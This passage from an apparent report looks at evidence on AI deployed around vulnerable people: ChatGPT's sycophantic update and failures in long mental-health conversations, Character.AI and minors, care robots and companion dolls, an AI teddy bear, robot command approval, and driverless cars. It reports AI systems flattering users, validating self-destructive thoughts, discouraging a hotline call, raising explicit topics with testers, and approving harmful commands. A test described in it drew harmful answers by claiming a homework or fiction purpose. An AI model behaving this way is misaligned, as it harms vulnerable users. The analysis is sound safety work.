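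Neither account gives sycophancy scores for the versions before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell from them how bad the failure was or how completely the rollback fixed it. The evidence that the new release rule lasted is better, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over its behaviour.

### Conversations with people in crisis

By 2025 OpenAI had been training its models for two years to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to steer suicidal users towards help. Its pre-release tests included questions about suicide. That August, it admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that it should have refused to give. A few weeks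 earlier, OpenAI had also conceded that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had prompted its August statement. That year, a California couple, Matt and Maria Raine, sued the company after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use".

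A later lawsuit describes a slower change. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for help with homework, cameras and hiking routes, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it led him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They also allege that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. OpenAI says that early court filings often leave out relevant facts.

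In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count and that the estimates might change materially. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

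Those rates help explain why a small trial misses the problem. Among 10,000 typical users, about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning in a week and about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the model treated all of them badly, the average satisfaction score would hardly change.

### Why harm over long conversations escapes tests

A typical safety test gives the model a prompt and grades its reply. The test is easy to repeat thousands of times, but it can catch only harm that appears in a single reply. In the Habib family's account, harm built up over months of philosophical discussion. A grader who saw only one of those replies, such as an accurate explanation of Nietzsche, would probably pass it.

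Small risks also add up. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1% over ten replies and 26% over 300. OpenAI's admission suggests that the risk per reply can also rise as a conversation goes on. If it rises to one in 100 after the first 200 replies, the chance over 300 replies is about 70%, but testers who stop after ten replies would still measure 1%.

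Developers also cannot test a new model just by replaying long past conversations. Once the new model answers differently, the user's recorded next message may no longer make sense. A person or a second model has to play the user and respond to what the new model writes, but people do this slowly and a model may do it unrealistically. A tester who pretends to be in despair for an afternoon also has not had the months of attachment or the sleepless nights that a real user may have had.

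Some risks emerge only across conversations. A person may hint at a wish to die on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. A model that has no record of Monday will treat Thursday's question as harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company addresses this problem with a separate model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. This still reduces users' privacy, because the company must retain notes about some of the most sensitive things they have told it.

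### How far the repairs worked

OpenAI changed both the model and the product. It added reminders to take breaks, and in September 2025 it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. On 3 October it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It then compared the new version with the one from 15 August.

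| Subject of conversation | Acceptable replies on hard test cases, August | October | Fall in unacceptable replies in real use | Fall in unacceptable replies from GPT-4o to October's GPT-5, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

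The model very likely improved, given the size and consistency of the gains, but the rise from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Any different model would tend to do better on cases chosen because the old one failed them. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good reply, trained the model to meet them and used language models to grade its replies.

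The clinicians, whose view is more independent, saw smaller gains. One might have expected larger ones, because they compared the October version with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse than the first GPT-5. They were judging especially hard cases, which may explain part of the gap. They also gave a reply the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model cannot satisfy all of them.

The falls in mishandled conversations in real use matter most to users, but OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If ChatGPT had been mishandling 10% of conversations with suicidal users, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%. Among 1.35 million people a week, that would be about 47,000 people. If it had been mishandling 1%, the number would be about 4,700.

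The addendum also shows that OpenAI had no tests for emotional reliance or for psychosis or mania when it launched the August version. When OpenAI later ran the psychosis and mania test on that version, nearly three quarters of its replies failed. The test cases were deliberately hard, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer bad replies, but OpenAI had released the model without measuring a problem it already knew about. It now includes both tests in its standard checks on new models.

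OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a set of difficult examples. In February 2026 it said it had developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, similar to the deployment simulation it uses more widely. In May it reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the gains across separate conversations were 39% and 52%. OpenAI again gave no starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model still failing most of the time, or from 60% to 90%.

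OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can notify someone the user has chosen. This could help where a better reply would not, but only if the user has chosen someone beforehand and the system recognises an emergency.

The lawsuits have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe while they encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. A California court is handling many of the private cases together. The claims in these cases remain unproven, but the lawsuits may eventually bring out internal test results and long chat records that OpenAI's own posts leave out.

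### Minors on companion chatbots

Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters based on films, books or their own imagination. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company said the platform was safe for users aged 13 and over, and that it was popular with children from its earliest days. Unlike users of a homework assistant, users of a companion chatbot want it to stay in character and be affectionate, which makes it hard to separate the intended behaviour from the failures.

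Parents, lawyers and reporters drew public attention to the problem. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters. Her lawsuit alleged that the company neither offered help nor told her when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Harrison Dupré and colleagues then found characters on the platform that romanticised suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from calling a hotline. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' cases.

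Character.AI first tried stricter filters and parental controls. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with characters, which SiliconANGLE (2025) said would affect about 10% of its 20 million users. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The company cited questions from regulators and others about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

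That explanation matters because a filter screens for bad messages. If months of friendly, permissible messages can leave a child isolated or dependent, a better filter will not solve the problem, and the company has to change the product or exclude the child. In this report's terms, Character.AI decided that it could no longer treat teenagers' open-ended chats as a safe domain. But Futurism's *Scratch That* noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits. Without that research, other developers do not learn from the withdrawal what length or kind of conversation is dangerous.

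Testers would have struggled to find this failure by imitating children, because an adult employee knows the character is fictional and goes home at the end of the day. Average use was 120 minutes a day, according to court papers quoted in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), and no ordinary test reproduces months of such use by a lonely 14-year-old.

The restriction also depends on knowing who is a child. According to the same court papers, more than 2.1 million US accounts, out of more than 21 million, have a declared age under 18. That figure leaves out children who claimed to be adults. Checking documents would catch more of them, but adults would have to hand over identification too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* that every form of age verification invades privacy.

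It is still unclear whether the ban made teenagers safer. Harm on Character.AI should fall if fewer children use it, but some may have moved to services with weaker safeguards. Teenagers also lost something they valued. *How do teens use AI companions?*, published in Business Standard, analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 in the platform's official online community. Most had created their own characters, and some used them to write long stories or calm themselves before an exam. The posts are good evidence that these benefits existed but weak evidence of how common they were, because people who join a fan community will be more enthusiastic than most users.

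In January 2026, Meta also announced that it would close its AI characters to teenagers until a revised version was ready, as The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and in August 2026 introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted mode with alerts for parents.

Two groups tested that mode in the autumn. Common Sense Media, a US child safety group, found that it refused sexual role-play and romantic relationships, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). But it talked to teenagers like a friend, and the alerts hardly ever went off. OpenAI objected that the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to become active, so many of the tests may have been run too early.

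The second test, described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, partly answers that objection. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, waited at least a day after linking four pairs of accounts, and two of the four parents still received no alert. The group also asked 120 questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 49 of the first answers harmful. It then continued the other 71 conversations for up to 20 minutes each, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction, and received a harmful answer in 49 of them. A test that stopped at the first answer would therefore have missed half of the failures. Because the researchers were trying to get harmful answers, the results do not show how often ordinary teenagers receive them.

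Common Sense Media also found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If the alerts depend on a long history, testers with new accounts will underestimate how well they work for established users. Parents also couldn't rely on them when a teenager opens an account in the middle of a crisis.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has chosen a buyer for its app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the sale, which excludes under-18s' accounts and data, still needs a judge's approval. The chief executive, Colin Adams, says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner is committed to the platform's safety standards. But a voluntary restriction lasts only as long as the owner wants it, and the next owner will take over a business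 that was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

### Whether developers could have foreseen these failures

OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. In May 2025 it said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Only real use could have shown that about one user in 670 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and its later models have to pass new tests.

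Critics reply that the harms were foreseeable and that the companies should have tested for them before release. In *It’s Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), Allie Maloney calls for a legal duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and publish their safety test results. Maloney notes that no US federal law specifically requires such testing.

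The critics are mostly right that these kinds of failure were predictable. OpenAI had told its models not to flatter people before it released one that did. It had trained them since early 2023 to respond to suicidal users, so it plainly expected such users, whatever a court decides about "unforeseeable use" in the Raine case. The breakdown in long conversations was harder to predict, but OpenAI could have looked for it by having testers talk for longer. At Meta, an internal document had permitted chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors, so that risk could have been discovered without mass deployment.

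Mandatory testing would not have caught every harm. Regulators would have to name the harms in advance, and a company's product could pass a test of single replies but still fail over three months of use. Tests of long conversations are also new, and nobody yet knows how well results from simulated teenagers predict what real ones experience.

Some opponents of regulation accept that the harms are real but object to blanket bans. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that such bans cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This approach is reasonable for a homework assistant, which can refuse role-play and remain useful. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot, whose appeal is the relationship, and it depends on parental alerts, which failed in both of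 the autumn's tests.

Companies could also have admitted users in a safer order, as Nolla did by starting with adults. Character.AI accepted 13-year-olds early and excluded them only after several families had sued. It could have opened to adults first, followed some of them through months of daily use, and looked for growing isolation or dependence before deciding whether to admit minors. It would have lost some of its keenest users, and adults would not have revealed every danger to children, but the company would have had some evidence about long conversations before children began having them.

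## What caregiving robots and companion devices have revealed

Care robots and companion dolls often contain the same kind of language model as a chatbot, and they have the same faults. They also have to recognize users' speech correctly, and if a robot has arms, its mistakes can cause physical injuries such as a broken hip.

Almost everything researchers have learned so far about caregiving robots and companion devices concerns conversation. Physical care needs separate evidence, because a robot that chats pleasantly in a waiting room may be useless at helping someone out of a chair.

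### How a language model gets into a robot

Suppose a man in a hospital asks a robot where the toilets are. Speech recognition software turns his question into text. A language model receives the text, along with standing instructions about the hospital and the robot's role, and writes a reply. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. In some robots the model can also pick from a fixed set of actions, such as pointing or calling a nurse, and ordinary control software then moves the motors.

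*A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that most systems used a language model mainly for conversation and reasoning. Robots that handle objects or people were less common and usually had a short list of permitted actions. Cameras mostly gave the model background information, and few robots used them to check an action while it was happening.

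Any step in this chain can fail. If the software transcribes "I forgot my tablets" as "I took my tablets", the model will congratulate the man. It cannot notice the mistake, because it never receives the sound. Even with a correct transcript, the model may invent an answer. If it can trigger actions, it may choose a permitted one at a bad moment, such as raising a robot arm that somebody is leaning on. Small error rates also compound. If hearing, answering and acting each succeed 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works only 86% of the time.

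Bahar Irfan and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in companion robots that held long conversations with older adults. Qiu and colleagues summarise that work and list broken conversations, dull replies and outdated information, which can frustrate or confuse people. Speech makes some of these problems worse, because the robot may start answering while someone pauses to find a word, and nobody can scroll back through a spoken reply. The information is outdated because the model has no information about events after its training unless the developer supplies it.

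Most of the 22 studies examined whether people could use the robot and whether they liked it. Few measured anyone's health, many were short, and many lacked a good comparison, such as the same service without a language model. Such studies can justify a longer trial of a robot, but they provide little evidence about whether a nurse could safely leave it alone with a patient.

### A hospital robot in Paris

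ARI is a wheeled humanoid robot that stands 1.65 metres tall and weighs 50 kilograms. Its arms cannot carry a load. Researchers tested it at a geriatric day hospital in Paris in 2023 and 2024, where it welcomed patients and their relatives, gave directions and offered entertainment.

The team worked in three waves and changed the robot after each of the first two, partly in response to users' comments. The first version relied largely on rules and stored answers. For the second, the team rebuilt the robot's conversation system around Vicuna-13B, a language model that ran offline. Blavette reports in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* that acceptability, a measure of people's willingness to use the robot, rose from 15.4 to 20.9 and then to 22.5 out of 30. Usability rose from 47.9 to 57.4 and then to 69.3 out of 100. Both final scores were still below the usual thresholds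 for a marketable product, 25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability.

Different people took part in each wave (14, then 43, then 40), so no participant compared the old robot with the new one. The share of participants who were relatives also rose from 21% to 40%, and relatives may find a talking robot easier to use than patients do.

The language model probably contributed less to the robot's usability than it is credited with. Usability rose by 9.5 points when the team added the model, and by another 11.9 points in the third wave, when the robot already had it. For that wave the team rewrote the model's instructions, but they also improved the speech recognition and added a display that showed when a conversation had started or ended. Some of the gain may have come from the better speech recognition.

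A second paper, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, covers what the robot did as well as what people thought of it. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues filmed 28 patients during the first two waves and classified the robot's errors in 130 exchanges, each of which could contain several kinds of error.

| Result of the exchange | Older system (36 exchanges) | With the language model (94 exchanges) |
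|---|---|---|
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Unrelated or unsuitable reply | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Reply cut off partway | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Patient's request met | 25.0% | 74.5% |

The improvement from 25% to 74.5% is too large to dismiss, even though the 94 later exchanges came from only 18 people and the team made other changes at the same time. But the upgraded system also stopped mid-sentence in about one exchange in seven, which the old one never did. In the researchers' example, the robot says the toilets are on the left "as you come out of" and then falls silent. A developer who reran only the tests that the old system had failed would have missed this new failure.

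The table probably overstates how well both versions performed. The analysis left out some patients whose sessions had technical malfunctions and some who refused to engage with the robot. None of the error categories covers fluent but false answers, so confidently directing a patient to the wrong corridor could have counted as a success. The sessions also took place in a quiet room with a researcher present, although the team intended the robot for a waiting area.

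### Five homes in New Hampshire

A team at the University of New Hampshire has put autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that the pilot involved five families for about six months each, and that one family had finished by November 2025.

The robots move around the house, read door and motion sensors, and start a set routine at a certain time or when the person takes a specific action. One robot reminds a man to take a walk with his wife when the temperature passes 65°F. Another household needed an alert because a husband recovering from a hip fracture sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

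The team chose these routines separately for each household because, according to Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, "Generalist AI is not ready yet" for robots that directly serve people in the community. The pilot therefore provides evidence about carefully customised robots, but little about what would happen if a general-purpose model chose the routines itself. The customising also limits what researchers can conclude from the five homes together, since each family in effect tested a different system.

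Researchers can learn things from six months in a home that they would miss in a 45-minute hospital session. One man initially liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he knew he could manage without it. A test on the first day would have recorded the reminder as a success. The team planned to follow the pilot with a larger randomised trial that would use the same routines for everyone.

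### Dolls for people who live alone

Talking dolls have reached far more people than robots like ARI. Hyodol is a soft doll that looks and talks like a grandchild, and South Korean local governments lend it to older people who live alone. It reminds them to eat and take their medicine, and it can converse using both scripts and ChatGPT. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*. The newspaper Segye Ilbo counted only about 500 across 185 municipalities. The company's figure includes dolls in nursing homes and private hands, but these seem unlikely to explain the gap. Nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many dolls are in use.

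The company designed Hyodol to seem dependent on its user. The doll asks people to hold its hand, and when they come home it says it has waited all day and begs, "Next time you go out, please take me with you!" Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, explains that many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty when nobody needs them. As with companion chatbots, this design makes it hard to tell the intended behaviour from a failure. A health worker in Yongin said in the Segye Ilbo article *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* that when staff take the doll away to wash it, some users worry and keep asking when it will be back.

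Many users are fond of the dolls. *“자식 같아요” 어르신 일상 파고든 ‘AI 돌봄 인형’* (Kim) cites surveys in one county in which an average of 91.2% wanted to keep using theirs. But when OpenAI tested its flattering update, users' approval was a poor guide to whether it benefited them, and the same may be true of the dolls.

SBS's *"내가 낳은 자식 같다" AI돌봄로봇의 등장* describes two studies that measured more than satisfaction, each with 169 older people living alone. In the first, from 2020, depression scores fell after about three months with the doll. This is encouraging, but the study came out two years before ChatGPT, so it tested a doll with a more limited repertoire. The second, from 2025, found that people who had owned a doll longer and used it more each day were less lonely but had fewer social contacts. The doll may have replaced some of those contacts, or people who were already losing touch with friends may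 have turned to it more. Only a study that follows people from before they receive a doll could distinguish between these explanations.

After a trial of about two years, South Korea's government nevertheless changed its rules so that long-term care insurance can help pay for conversational devices like the Hyodol doll. A nurse who recommends the doll told The Straits Times that it eases depression, but she worried that families might visit less. An insurer could check whether they do by recording visits before and after each doll arrives.

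The most serious error in the Korean reporting involved an older person who was out walking with Hyodol and asked to hear the sound of a stream. The person followed the doll's answer and went missing in the mountains, according to Kwon Jin, a professor of social welfare who described the case to Segye Ilbo. The account is second-hand and undated, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT or a script produced the answer. Still, because the doll asks to come along on outings, it will end up giving advice in places its maker never tested.

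Users have also raised subjects that the makers did not plan for. The company behind Chorongi, a rival doll, found that 60% of its male users talked to it about sex, and it built a filter in response. Segye Ilbo's *돌봄AI ‘윤리적 가이드라인’ 고민할 때* adds that two of six older people who had made such remarks had dementia, so a filter that only blocks the words would miss a possible symptom. The company suggests treating these remarks as a sign of dementia or depression, but the doll would then be a diagnostic tool, and that use needs its own evidence.

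### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of four AI toys. Most of the attention went to Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI had rolled back that model in the spring because it flattered users. The bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. It also explained how to light a match and talked about sex in detail, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports.

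PIRG's researchers conceded that a child would be unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear or to ask follow-up questions as an adult would. They were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit topics of its own, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). The tests cannot show how often this would happen when children play with the bear. A more ordinary danger is that a five-year-old might well ask where to find matches, a question that can usually be answered safely for an adult.

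OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors. FoloToy then halted sales of all its products and began a safety audit. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* found the bear still listed online but sold out.

Because OpenAI provides its models as a service, it can cut off a toymaker without recalling any toys. OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors developers to make sure its services do not harm minors (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*), but it acted after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it. Under the rules for GPT-3 in 2020, a reviewer would have had to consider a talking bear for children before it went on sale. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, pointed out that plenty of other AI toys remained available. Their makers also cannot learn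 from a suspension which safeguard failed.

### Commands a robot should refuse

Kumma could talk about matches but could not pick them up. Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues studied which tasks language models would approve if they controlled a robot that could pick things up. They tested everyday scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and based the harmful tasks on research and on FBI reports about abuse involving technology. Some instructions stated the harm openly and others implied it.

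*Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (The Robot Report, 2025) reports that every model failed, each approving at least one command that could lead to serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, which people who rely on such aids compare to breaking someone's leg. Several rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph someone in the shower without consent.

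These results concern the commands that models approved. A real robot might lack the skill to carry them out, or a separate safety system might stop it. The finding that every model failed is also not a failure rate, and newer models may refuse more of these commands. But the study is good evidence for the researchers' more modest conclusion that a language model should not be the only thing controlling a robot around vulnerable people. They want independent safety certification, with standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

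Taking away a walking frame is a hard case for a robot because carers routinely fold the frame and put it aside once the person has sat down. A robot that always refused to do this would be a nuisance, but it could strand someone in the bathroom if it always agreed.

### Hazards that depend on context

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, explain why the usual methods of robot safety fail in such cases. Engineers traditionally define a set of dangerous physical states, *D*, and design the controller to keep the robot and its surroundings out of it. *D* might include every state in which the arm presses on a person with more than a certain force. Given a good model of the robot, engineers can sometimes prove that it will stay outside *D*.

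For a home robot, the dangerous set also depends on the situation *c*, so it becomes *D*(*c*). A bowl of peanuts on a table is harmless until a guest with an allergy sits down. The paper's other examples include a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry in the hand of a one-year-old. The robot cannot detect these dangers just by measuring positions and forces more precisely, because it also needs information about what a heater does and who is in the room.

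Nobody can list every such rule. A home with 200 kinds of object, 20 places to put them and ten relevant facts about the people who live there has 40,000 combinations. The order of events adds more, because a robot has to remember not to pick up a jar by its lid if someone loosened the lid ten minutes ago.

Harm from context may also be delayed. A collision happens immediately, but the blanket may catch fire an hour after the robot puts it down and records the task as complete. A developer who measures completed tasks would count the task as a success until somebody connected the fire to the robot.

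As a safeguard, a robot could ask a person when it is unsure. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many questions would overwhelm the people answering them, and a robot may also be confidently wrong and so not ask. A second system could watch the robot and block dangerous actions, but it would need to understand the home almost as broadly as the robot does. Better hardware helps with some hazards. For instance, a robot that cannot smell may serve spoiled milk however capable its model is.

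The same paper argues that testing safety in the real world is "unsafe by definition", as well as slow and expensive, so most of the evidence must come from simulations and other tests away from users. This is persuasive for hazards such as peanuts and space heaters, which a developer can simulate, but less so for the man who came to resent his shoe reminder or the walker who wanted to hear a stream, because a developer has to think of a situation before simulating it. Low-risk use in real homes can suggest more situations to simulate.

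### NEO, a home robot with remote operators

The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. Early buyers pay $20,000, and 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* also lists a later subscription at $499 a month. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body to make contact with people safer.

1X controls the uses, supervision and access of its NEO robot at the same time. NEO will at first be able to do only basic tasks by itself, and the Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that 1X will initially block cooking completely. For a job NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual reality headset. Lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. Each session also provides training data, which should reduce the help NEO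 needs with similar jobs later. Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data.

Blocking a robot from cooking is a sensible first limit because it removes many of the ways the robot could start a kitchen fire. Some hazards that depend on context remain, since a robot that only tidies can still put a blanket on a heater or move a walking frame out of reach.

Remote operators make a robot's safety record harder to interpret. If 1X's robot NEO unloads a thousand dishwashers without an accident but a person guides it through 900 of them, only the other 100 are evidence of how safely it works alone. Operators will also tend to take the hardest jobs, so the robot's own record will come mostly from easy ones. 1X could publish separate figures for each kind of task, with and without a person in control, before it reduces the operators' role.

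Some robot failures are not caused by the AI, so a better language model would not prevent them. In an early demonstration for journalists, a human controlled NEO's every movement, and the robot still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

Deliveries of 1X's NEO to customers do not appear to have begun. On 10 November 2026 SMARTmania reported that some American buyers should receive a robot before the end of the year, with other countries to follow from 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the factory's first robots went to research and to tests in homes. Employees were first in line to try them. Like OpenAI's staff, these employees are useful first users, but their experience will reveal little about how NEO behaves around someone frail or confused.

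### The thin record on physical care

There is almost no record of general-purpose models providing physical care. Qiu and colleagues' table of design features includes two examples of robots that assist physically, a voice interface for an assistive robot and ARI, whose arms cannot carry a load. Yang Young-ae, a professor of occupational therapy, told Segye Ilbo that South Korea has no robots that physically look after people at home. Japan has machines that remove a person's waste and then wash and dry them, and its care insurance helped these machines spread, but each does a single job and needs no general-purpose model.

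Robots have advanced faster at household chores. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes that it had never seen, with no extra training for any of them. The robot completed 56% of trials in which it had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A comparable model without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. That is rapid progress, but these chores don't involve handling a person, who may flinch or grab the robot's arm. A failed attempt to lift someone out of bed may also leave them on the floor, which is far more serious than a badly made bed.

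Sales figures can overstate how much experience there is with robots in caregiving. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) reports that 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centres that collect training data. Using robots in those settings would not show how they treat a patient who panics halfway through a lift.

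Collecting evidence that a robot lifts people safely will be slow. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 lifts without a drop to be 95% confident that the robot drops people less than once in 1,000 lifts. One robot that lifts one person four times a day would take about two years. Fifty robots could complete them in 15 days, but all fifty people would be relying from the start on a machine with almost no record.

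## What driverless vehicles have revealed

Driverless taxis have a long record of acting in the physical world, which care robots lack. The leading US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

Outsiders can also follow Waymo's faults in unusual detail. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which publishes the filing. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that carmakers must do this even if they have already fixed the fault. A recall of driverless taxis is therefore often a notice about a software change, and the cars usually stay on the road. In May 2025,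 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that sometimes failed to detect gates and chains, although it had updated all of them months earlier. The fault had led to at least seven low-speed crashes.

### How a driving domain grows

Waymo took its cars onto freeways in steps, at first only with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who could take over. In 2024 it removed the safety driver on freeways in Phoenix and carried its own employees, then paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In November 2025 it began offering freeway trips to selected members of the public in Los Angeles. One of the first passengers told FOX 11, in *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, that the car kept mostly to the right and never exceeded 65 miles per hour.

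Waymo limited who could ride in Los Angeles but let its cars use any freeway in its service area. Limiting the riders kept the number of trips small but didn't make each trip easier, because the cars encountered the same roadworks whoever was riding.

A small trial may also include very few lane closures. If a car met one once in 2,000 trips, a trial of 5,000 trips would include only two or three.

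A company can widen a driving domain by adding freeways, cities, kinds of weather or hours of the day. A good record in dry Phoenix is little evidence of how the cars will handle a Texas flood. By autumn 2026 Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 15 areas. It had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in that city tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. A growing fleet can therefore expose more people to failures even as each mile becomes safer.

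### How general the driving models are

Driverless cars have traditionally divided the work of driving among several programs. One identifies objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans the car's path. Waymo's researchers have tried giving all three jobs to one model. In *EMMA*, Hwang and colleagues (2024) adapted Google's general-purpose model Gemini to plan a car's path from camera images and a written route instruction. EMMA was a research model with serious limits. It could handle only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

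Waymo described a broader system in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its foundation model, a large model that the company adapts for several jobs, supports the driving software, a traffic simulator and a program that evaluates driving. One part of the model processes sensor data quickly. A slower part, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle that the car has room to pass but should avoid. Waymo then trains smaller models to imitate the large ones and runs the smaller models in the car.

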